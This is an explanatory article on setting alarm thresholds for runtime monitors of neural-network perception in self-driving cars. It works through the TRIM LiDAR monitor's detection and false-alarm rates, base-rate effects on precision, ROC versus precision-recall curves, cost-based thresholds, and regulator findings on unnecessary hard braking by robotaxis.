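# Choosing alarm thresholds for perception monitors when hazards are rare

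## What a perception monitor does and what its threshold decides

A perception monitor watches a learned perception system while it runs and estimates whether its output is reliable. The perception system is usually a neural network that turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. Engineers cannot write a full specification for such a network or test it on every scene it will meet, and it can be wrong with high confidence. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) therefore treat monitors as a form of fault tolerance. They assume the network will sometimes fail, and they want the monitor to catch the failure before the vehicle or robot acts on it.

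At each moment, a perception monitor computes a score that rises with the estimated risk, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real failures but also causes more false alarms. The threshold is hardest to choose when hazards are rare. Harmless moments then outnumber hazardous ones so heavily that even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones, and developers have few hazards to test a threshold on.

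### From a laser scan to an alarm

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for a car that senses the road with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each scan, or frame, is a cloud of points in space. The detector, a neural network named CenterPoint, uses these points to draw boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and reflects only a few pulses. The detector may draw correct boxes around everything else and none around the pedestrian. Its output doesn't show that anything is missing, so the software that plans the car's path continues as if the pedestrian were not there.

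The detector's own confidence is little help here, because it applies only to the boxes the detector outputs, and a missed pedestrian has no box. TRIM instead uses the detector's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to the boxes. These are grouped into channels, each a map of the scene. For each channel, the monitor computes five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The version that worked best uses two early layers with 384 channels in total, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small second network takes these numbers for four consecutive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the detector is currently missing a road user. Yatbaz and colleagues trained this network on 22,507 labeled frames and left the detector unchanged.

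The threshold is 0.5, so a score of 0.62 would raise an alarm and a score of 0.41 would not. Applying the threshold discards any other information the score might have given about the degree of risk.

A system's fallback is what it does when the monitor raises an alarm. TRIM has no fallback, and Ferreira and colleagues found that most monitoring research also stops at raising the alarm. The simplest fallback they describe is switching to a more basic controller that doesn't use the suspect perception. Few such controllers exist for machines that depend on vision, so the usual choices are to hand control to a human or to brake hard. A handover is hazardous when there are only seconds to react, and an emergency stop on a highway may cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A false alarm can therefore create danger as well as inconvenience.

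*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitoring system that can brake the car. The system uses its own LiDAR, separate from the main perception system. Its software discards points outside the corridor the car is about to drive through, groups the rest into objects, and tracks them from scan to scan. A risk analyzer then combines the tracked objects with the car's own motion, and the result determines whether the car brakes.

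### What should trigger an alarm

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish two definitions of a hazard. Under the novelty definition, a hazard is an input unlike the training data, called "out-of-distribution". Under the error definition, a hazard is an input on which the network's output is wrong, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Guérin and colleagues call this "out-of-model-scope".

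The same alarm can be correct under one definition of a hazard and false under another. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector to find the runway in synthetic images of an aircraft's landing approach. Their novelty monitor measures four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raises an alarm when any of them falls in the extreme tails of the training images. If an image has slight random noise added but the detector still places its box correctly, it is a hazard under the novelty definition but not under the error definition. In the experiment, the monitor flagged nearly all of the mildly noisy images, but the detector was right on about 68% of them, so most of these alarms were false under the error definition.

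The opposite case occurred in the clean images, where the detector was wrong on 20% by a strict measure of how well its box overlapped the true runway. The novelty monitor raised no alarm for about four in five of those errors.

Part of that gap arises because the monitor is crude, since four image properties capture little of what a scene contains. But Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect novelty detector would not close it. They simulated one using the known labels of 27 test datasets and measured how many of two image classifiers' errors it would catch. The most favorable setting was one where the new images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments, because the classifiers also made errors on familiar images. It did worse on corrupted images. There is also no clear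 boundary between familiar and novel images. When the researchers brightened a set of photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and no step clearly marked where the photographs stopped resembling the training data.

The novelty definition has some advantages. A developer can build a novelty monitor without any examples of failure, and can run it before the network processes the image. Dario and colleagues accept its heavy rejection of noisy and foggy images, arguing that such conditions are rare in practice. An alarm also seems right for some inputs even if the network happens to guess correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market, which is outside the conditions for which anyone has claimed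 that the car is safe. But the error definition is more useful for choosing a threshold, because anyone with a labeled test set can run the network, mark where it was wrong, and count misses and false alarms at every threshold.

Someone has to decide which errors matter. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) points out that an undetected pedestrian on the sidewalk is less hazardous than one in the lane. Yatbaz and colleagues count a frame as a hazard if at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 meters ahead and 5.5 meters to either side has no matching box within 3 meters. Duration can matter too, since a single missed frame may be far from causing an accident. In the scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car closes in on a stopped vehicle, and tracking software keeps track of the vehicle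 through brief gaps in detection. The tracker loses it only after nine missed frames in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash.

These decisions greatly change the number of hazards. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored perception errors in two driving datasets by measures such as the braking or steering they would demand. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds of seriousness. A designer who counted only the remaining 7% to 35% as hazards would have far fewer examples for tuning the monitor.

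### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Once the definition of a hazard is fixed, every case falls into one of four groups. Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and 918 of the frames were hazards. They report average rates over three training runs; multiplied out, the rates for the best version at a threshold of 0.5 give roughly these counts:

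| | Hazard (a road user missed) | Ordinary frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 607 true alarms | 1,887 false alarms | 2,494 |
| No alarm | 311 misses | 3,214 correct silences | 3,525 |
| Total | 918 | 5,101 | 6,019 |

All the basic rates are ratios of these counts, and they differ in what they divide by.

- **Detection rate**, also called recall: the share of hazards that trigger an alarm, 607 of 918, or 66%.
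- **Miss rate**: the share of hazards that trigger none, 311 of 918, or 34%.
- **False-alarm rate**: the share of ordinary cases that trigger an alarm, 1,887 of 5,101, or 37%.
- **Precision**: the share of alarms raised on real hazards, 607 of 2,494, or 24%.
- **Prevalence**: the share of all cases that are hazards, 918 of 6,019, or 15%.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the table. Precision is calculated from both, so it drops when hazards become rarer, even if the monitor stays the same.

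Some studies divide by all cases instead, which gives lower figures. With three monitors in series on the clean runway images, Dario and colleagues report correct alarms on 9.7% of all images, missed errors on 10.5% and false alarms on 31.1%. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images, so the miss rate as defined here is 10.5 out of 20.2, or 52%. It was right on the other 79.8%, so the false-alarm rate is 31.1 out of 79.8, or 39%.

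### The operating curve

The detection rate is the probability that the score s exceeds the threshold t for a hazard, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that s > t for an ordinary case. Raising t can lower both rates and never raises either. Detecting more hazards by changing the threshold therefore requires lowering t, which risks more false alarms.

The operating curve, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every value of t. Each threshold corresponds to one operating point on the curve. An uninformative score gives a straight diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a good score gives a curve that bends toward the corner where the monitor catches every hazard and raises no false alarms. TRIM's curve is much closer to the diagonal than to that corner. To catch 50% of hazards, it raises alarms on 24% of ordinary frames. At 80% detection the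 false-alarm rate is 50%, at 95% it is 76%, and at 99% it is above 90%, so an alarm gives almost no information about whether a hazard is present. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as one signal to combine with other evidence.

A high detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor works well. One simple baseline in the same study, which treats low detector confidence as risk, caught 98% of the hazards but also raised alarms on 99% of the ordinary frames.

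A curve also allows a fair comparison between two monitors, because it shows their false-alarm rates at the same detection rate. With both set to catch 80% of hazards, the four-frame version of TRIM had a false-alarm rate of 50.2%, against 53.5% for a version that used only the current frame, so the added frames improved the curve only slightly. A shared threshold of 0.5 put the two versions at different points on their curves. The single-frame version caught more hazards (73.5% against 66.1%) but also had a higher false-alarm rate (47.3% against 37.0%), so these figures alone don't show which is better.

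The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The four-frame TRIM reaches 0.704 and the single-frame version 0.686. Across the three training runs, the AUROC of the four-frame version varied by only about 0.003, while its detection rate at the 0.5 threshold varied by about ten percentage points. Retraining barely changed the curve but moved the operating point a long way along it, which is a good reason to set the threshold separately for every trained copy.

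AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In another comparison from the same study, lengthening the window from four frames to eight raised the AUROC only from 0.692 to 0.697 but cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 83% to 77%. Someone who needs that detection rate would care about the drop in false alarms but could easily miss it by looking only at the AUROC.

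Improving a monitor's ROC curve requires a better score. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested several scores on one camera-based detector, defining a hazard as an image in which the detector missed at least one person. Three novelty scores reached AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.54, close to guessing, and no choice of threshold could have raised them to the 0.93 that the researchers' own score reached. That score measures the angle between the detector's internal features and those of a general-purpose vision model, with a wide angle indicating risk. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because they trained their score on images labeled by whether the detector had missed someone, but fitted the novelty scores only to images without a miss. Their training set also contained tens of thousands of labeled photographs, including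 many with misses, and a developer whose hazards are rare may have nothing comparable.

A monitor that scores inputs well still needs a good threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not guarantee that it is easy to find. In their tests on image classifiers, they first chose thresholds by maximizing F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test image.

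### Rates need a unit

The counts for TRIM are of frames, but a rate can also be measured per episode, meaning one complete run such as a drive segment or a single attempt at a robot task, or per hour of operation. Studies mix these units. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), on warnings of hidden approaching hazards, reports detection per hazard (88%), false alarms per hazard-free hour (107) and AUROC per short window of data (0.70), which are not interchangeable. The nuScenes scenes last 20 seconds and are labeled twice a second, so each has about 40 labeled frames. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame therefore has about 40 chances to raise a false alarm in a scene where nothing is wrong.

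## How rarity makes most alarms false

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame is low enough depends on how many ordinary frames the monitor processes for each hazard. If one frame in 10,000 is a hazard, a million frames contain 100 hazards and 999,900 ordinary frames. A monitor that detects 90% of hazards and raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary frames will produce 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%.

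Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates. Write π for the prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are hazards with an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are ordinary cases with an alarm. The same rule is easier to reason with as odds, the number of true alarms for each false one:

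precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [D / F]

The first bracket is the number of hazards per ordinary case, which the threshold doesn't affect. The second is how many times more likely an alarm is on a hazard than on an ordinary case. In the example it is 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 90. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 111.

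The table gives the precision of a monitor that catches 90% of hazards, at four false-alarm rates.

| Prevalence | F = 10% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Each tenfold drop in prevalence requires roughly a tenfold drop in the false-alarm rate to keep precision the same. For half of all alarms to be real, F must equal D × π / (1 − π), which for rare hazards is slightly less than the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this monitor could raise at most one false alarm in about 11,000 ordinary frames.

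### Early statements of the argument

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the monitor's accuracy alone and ignore how rare the hazard is. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate may give drivers mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare.

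In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published two years later, Axelsson (1999) calculated the precision of software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affected ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 were hazards. A detector that caught every intrusion, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of them, precision would fall to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate tenfold while still catching every intrusion would reduce precision much more, from 66% to about 17%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. His intrusion figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds wherever hazards are this rare.

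In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms when precision is low. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and steel mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley, reviewing how people use automation, also named false alarms as a common reason for neglecting it. They attributed many of these alarms to designers who had ignored the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

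Frequent false alarms can also make drivers respond worse. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 40 people each completed two simulated drives with 32 alarms per drive. In one drive 24 of the alarms were real, and in the other only 8 were. Drivers correctly took no action on 98% of the false alarms in the more reliable drive but on only 61% in the less reliable one, where they often braked or swerved unnecessarily. They reacted about as fast to real frontal collision warnings in both drives, but in the less reliable drive they reacted more slowly to real warnings of cars approaching quickly from behind, and the share of correct responses to those warnings fell from 86% to 58%. Even that drive had a precision of 25%, far higher than most of the lower half of the table. Distrust doesn't affect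 an automatic fallback, but the fallback acts on every alarm, so at 1% precision it would brake 99 times without cause for each real hazard.

### How much an alarm from TRIM reveals

The table below applies these formulas to TRIM, the LiDAR research monitor from October 2026. Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on 560 nuScenes scenes, tuned it on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. Those last 150 scenes provided the 6,019 test frames, of which 15.25% were hazards. The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are the ones they reported, and the other columns are calculated from those rates.

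| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on the test set | Real alarms if 1 frame in 10,000 is a hazard | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% | 1 in 4,800 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% | 1 in 6,300 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% | 1 in 7,100 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% | 1 in 8,000 | 0.31 |

At 95% detection, the monitor catches about 872 of the 918 hazards and raises about 3,872 false alarms, so 18% of its alarms are real. A frame picked at random has a 15% chance of being a hazard, so an alarm adds very little information. A simpler score is the distance from a frame's activations to those of the 50 most similar training frames without a miss. It does slightly worse: its false-alarm rate is 87%, and 16% of its alarms are real.

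The test set has many hazards because a frame counts as hazardous if the detector misses even one road user in the corridor ahead. A production system with a better detector and a narrower definition of a hazard would have fewer. If 1 frame in 10,000 were hazardous, one would occur about every 83 minutes at the two frames per second that nuScenes labels. TRIM set to 95% detection would raise about 7,600 false alarms in that time. These would often come in long runs, so a driver would notice fewer separate alarms, but the monitor would be in alarm for about three-quarters of the drive. Adding other monitors helps only if they provide independent evidence. At 50% detection, an alarm from TRIM roughly doubles the odds of a hazard, so thirteen independent monitors of that quality would all have to raise an alarm before a hazard became more likely than not.

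This extrapolation assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same as prevalence falls, but they may not. If hazards become rarer because engineers have improved the detector, the remaining misses could be the ones that are hardest to detect from its activations. The test rates are also somewhat favorable, because Yatbaz and colleagues set the threshold for each detection rate using the test frames themselves. A developer has to set the threshold beforehand on other data, and TRIM's AUROC was 0.736 on the tuning scenes but 0.704 on the test scenes, so the two sets differed.

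A much better monitor's false-alarm rate would be hard to measure. If 1 frame in 10,000 contains a hazard and the monitor detects 95% of hazards, its false-alarm rate must be just under 0.01% for half its alarms to be real. The nuScenes test set has 5,101 ordinary frames, in which such a monitor would raise half a false alarm on average. That set is too small to distinguish it from a monitor several times worse.

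### What the usual summary figures hide

Accuracy, the share of all cases the monitor gets right, is the most misleading summary. On TRIM's test set, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 85% of frames, while TRIM at its threshold of 0.5 is right on 63%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, constructed a starker example with a prevalence of 1%. A rule that never alarms scores 99.0%, while a useful monitor that catches 80% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 5% scores 94.9%. Accuracy equals πD + (1 − π)(1 − F), where π is the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, so at 1% prevalence the detection rate has a weight of only 0.01.

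Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging D and 1 − F with equal weight, which lowers the silent rule's score to 0.5. But this average doesn't depend on prevalence. In another scenario from Baygin and colleagues, hazards fall from half of all cases to 1 in 1,000 while the detection rate stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10%. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85, while precision falls from 89% to 0.8%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the esophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can therefore overstate a system's usefulness when real cases are rare.

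AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hazards are. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which AUROC is 0.934 whether hazards make up 50% or 5% of cases, although precision drops from 94% to 47%. This makes AUROC good for comparing scores across datasets, but because it averages over all thresholds, it can hide a decisive difference between monitors. Suppose a system can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01%. One monitor might catch every hazard within that limit, while another catches none until its false-alarm rate is just above the limit, where it catches them all. The second monitor is useless for this system, yet its AUROC could be 0.9999, compared with 1 for the first.

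The false-alarm rate at 95% detection at least describes a point where someone might run the monitor, but it still takes no account of prevalence. For the best version of TRIM, using four frames instead of one cut the rate from 82% to 76%. At 1 hazard in 10,000, that only changes the share of alarms that are real from one in 8,600 to one in 8,000. The rate is also unreliable when hazards are scarce, because with only 20, the threshold for 95% detection is the second-lowest hazard score.

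F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, does depend on how rare hazards are. It is twice the number of true alarms, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. A false alarm and a miss therefore count equally, though designers would rarely weigh them that way. TRIM's F1 is 0.35 when it misses half of all hazards and 0.31 when it misses one in twenty, so a developer who maximized F1 would choose the setting that misses half.

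### ROC curves against precision-recall curves

Because of these problems, many researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold varies. An uninformative score gives a flat line with precision equal to the prevalence, so this baseline falls as hazards become rarer. The area under the curve, often computed as "average precision", summarizes it in a single number, as AUROC does for the ROC curve.

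Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead readers when hazards are rare, because readers take a low false-alarm rate to mean that most alarms are right. Their example has 20 cases, a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Precision is 60% with 10 hazards and 33% with 5, but the ROC point is the same. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, similarly selects models by average precision because a screening tool works with the highest-scoring cases, and it reports AUROC as well.

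Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows the prevalence can convert each of its points to a precision. In their simulations, the same ROC point gave a precision of 0.87 with nine ordinary cases per hazard and 0.39 with 99. They attribute this difference to the dataset, since the classifier was the same. The area under the precision-recall curve also changed with prevalence, even after they subtracted the chance level or divided by it. For those who care about low false-alarm rates, they recommend a partial AUROC, which is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 10%. It distinguished two simulated classifiers whose full AUROCs were similar.

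The mathematics in McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, shows exactly how the two areas differ. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen hazard, F(t) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all cases that score above t. Then, averaging over hazards:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t)

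Dividing by A(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where few cases score above t. The same false-alarm rate counts 50 times as much at a threshold that 1% of cases exceed as at one that 50% exceed. McDermott and colleagues conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They recommend it when false alarms do more harm than misses, and AUROC when misses do more harm, because a system that must avoid misses will run at a low threshold. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for imbalanced data; 167 of those cited no source.

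The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. If one monitor's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, a result that *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) restates. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore rank two monitors differently only when the monitors' curves cross. For choosing a threshold, Richardson and colleagues' case for ROC curves is stronger, because a precision-recall curve depends on how common hazards are in the test set. TRIM's precision-recall curve would show precisions of around 20%, more than a thousand times too high for a road where one frame in 10,000 is a hazard. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise estimates when the sample is small and hazards are few. It is safer to measure the ROC points and calculate precision from the prevalence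 expected in service.

Neither area under the curve is well suited to a monitor for rare hazards. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are serious, as they are here, but false alarms can also make the monitor unusable. Comparing detection rates at the highest false-alarm rate the system can tolerate addresses both concerns. For rare hazards, that false-alarm rate is far below the 10% used in the simulations.

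### Rebalanced data and the 0.5 cut-off

Developers with few examples of hazards often oversample them during training. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on a set of frames in which only 13.5% were hazards, using a sampler that balances the two classes. This changes the meaning of the score, which now reflects the hazard rate in the balanced sample rather than the original one.

Let r be how many times likelier a given set of activations is in a hazard than in an ordinary frame. In service, the odds that the frame is a hazard are r × π / (1 − π). In training data split evenly between the two classes, the odds are simply r, and an ideal network learns a score s for which s / (1 − s) = r. The true probability p in service then follows from:

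p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.5 means that r is 1, so the activations provide no evidence for or against a hazard and p equals the prevalence, which is 15% on TRIM's test set and 0.01% where one frame in 10,000 is a hazard. At the lower prevalence, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and a hazard is more likely than not only if the score exceeds 0.9999.

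The formula is only approximate for TRIM, because its training also used focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already classifies well and distorts the scores further. The test results still fit the explanation. If the scores were true probabilities, at least half of the alarms above 0.5 would be real, but only 24% were.

The conversion from s to p keeps all cases in the same order, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged. A developer can still use the rebalanced score, provided the threshold is chosen from data rather than set at 0.5. Rebalancing the tuning data is harmless for a rule that fixes the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, since each depends on only one class. But it distorts precision, F1 and accuracy, which makes any rule based on them unreliable. For example, the monitor at the start of this section, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of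 1%, would have a precision of 99% on evenly balanced tuning data and 0.9% in service.

Even without rebalancing, 0.5 is only one possible threshold. For one set of simulated scores in which 10% of cases were hazards, Baygin and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 caught 82% of hazards with 60% precision. Requiring 95% detection lowered the threshold to 0.28 and the precision to 35%. Maximizing F1 raised the threshold to 0.57, and the monitor then missed 22% of hazards.

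## Setting the threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms

Maximizing F1 and requiring 95% detection gave different thresholds for the same scores because each rule implies a different, unstated weighting of misses against false alarms. A developer can instead assign a cost to each kind of error and raise an alarm whenever that costs less on average than staying silent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing, for each case, the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possible true class.

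A monitor with one alarm needs only two costs. C_false is the extra cost of an alarm in an ordinary case, and C_miss is the harm that an alarm would avert in a hazard. If p is the probability that the current case is a hazard, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_miss is usually less than the full cost of a crash. If braking at the alarm would prevent 40% of crashes and not affect the others, C_miss is 40% of the crash cost. If the alarm comes too late for braking to help, C_miss is zero.

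### The required likelihood ratio

As the previous section showed, the odds of a hazard are π / (1 − π) times r, which is known as the likelihood ratio. Substituting this into the rule gives the likelihood ratio at which an alarm starts to pay:

likelihood ratio > [C_false / C_miss] × [(1 − π) / π]

Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one case in 100,000 is a hazard. The monitor should then alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99,999 / 10,000, or about 10, which is equivalent to alarming when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1 in 10,001. If the monitor uses an ideal score s trained on evenly balanced data, the likelihood ratio is s / (1 − s), and the threshold on s is 10/11, or about 0.91.

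The same number is a slope on the operating curve. The expected cost per case is

π × (1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − π) × F × C_false

Lowering the threshold slightly raises both the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F. This reduces the expected cost as long as D rises by more than [C_false / C_miss] × [(1 − π) / π] for each unit increase in F. The best operating point is where the slope of the curve of D against F has fallen to that value. In the example, D must rise by at least ten percentage points for each additional percentage point of F.

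A simpler test of whether a given operating point is better than having no monitor is whether D / F exceeds the same number. The monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate passes easily, with a D / F of 90. In a million cases, it catches 9 of the 10 hazards and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Catching those hazards averts harm equivalent to 90,000 false alarms, so the monitor is well worth running at these costs, even though fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. TRIM fails because its D / F is only 2.1 at 50% detection. It would avert harm equivalent to 50,000 false alarms while raising about 239,000. Its settings with higher detection rates do even worse.

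### Errors in the costs and in the probabilities

Nobody knows the cost ratio exactly, so it matters how much harm a wrong estimate does. Suppose a monitor's scores for hazards and for ordinary cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the average hazard scores three standard deviations higher than the average ordinary case. The monitor's AUROC is then 0.98. The true cost ratio is 10,000 to 1 and the prevalence is 1 in 100,000, as before. The table shows the effect of setting the threshold with a ratio ten times too high or too low. Its last column uses the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

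| Cost ratio used | Required likelihood ratio | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 | 1 | 93% | 6.7% | 73,500 |
| 10,000 to 1 (correct) | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 34,900 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100 | 49% | 0.12% | 52,600 |
| No alarms at all | – | 0% | 0% | 100,000 |

Overstating the cost of a miss tenfold when setting the threshold roughly doubles the total cost, and understating it tenfold raises the total cost by about half. This monitor is good enough to remain better than no monitor despite either error, but the same error could make a weaker monitor worse than none.

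The rule multiplies the miss cost by the prevalence, so overestimating either one by a factor of ten makes the required likelihood ratio about ten times too low. Overestimating both by that much makes it about a hundred times too low.

The monitor's probabilities can be wrong in the same way. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) notes that adjusting a threshold to the costs works if the probability estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 10,000 of the cases given a probability of 1 in 10,000 are hazards. Calibration is easy to check for common events, but here the decision depends on probabilities near 0.0001. If the monitor gives 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.001, the error is only 0.0009. That error would barely affect any measure that averages the absolute gap between predicted and actual rates, but it would make the threshold wrong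 by a factor of ten.

Checking that part of the scale directly takes a lot of data. A sample of 100,000 cases with probabilities near 0.0001 would contain about ten hazards, and a count of ten is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18. For the monitor in the table, a developer would need about seven million cases to get 100,000 within a factor of two of the threshold. A developer without such data has to extrapolate from more common scores, and the expected-cost rule then depends on the shape assumed for the tail.

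### What a false alarm costs on the road

A false alarm that triggers hard braking as the fallback can be much worse than the nuisance implied by a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The best public evidence comes from investigations by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They cover whole driving systems rather than separate perception monitors, but they show what can happen when a car brakes without good reason.

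NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) closed an investigation of the robotaxi company Cruise. The regulator examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user (a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its vehicles for a software update and listed an erroneous response to a perceived risk ahead as one of the faults. The regulator also reviewed cases where cars had stopped and stayed put. It found no crashes or injuries among them, but judged that the danger depends heavily on where the car is standing.

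Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. The events include necessary braking, so the rate for false alarms alone is unknown. If false alarms caused crashes at the same rate, and each crash were as harmful as the one a true alarm prevents, C_miss could be at most 760 times C_false. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the required likelihood ratio would then be at least 130 instead of 10.

The robotaxi company Zoox had a similar problem. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), its vehicles contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. Zoox described two of them in its recall filing. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly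 behind another Zoox vehicle. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle ran into the vehicle.

People inside the car can be hurt too. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) summarizes a review of US workplace-injury data by the news site TechCrunch. A contractor that employs test drivers for the robotaxi company Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, caused largely by aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers described abrupt stops, some for nonexistent road debris. Gizmodo counted more than 20 reported injuries across the two companies. Both companies pointed to the millions of miles their test fleets had driven, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary.

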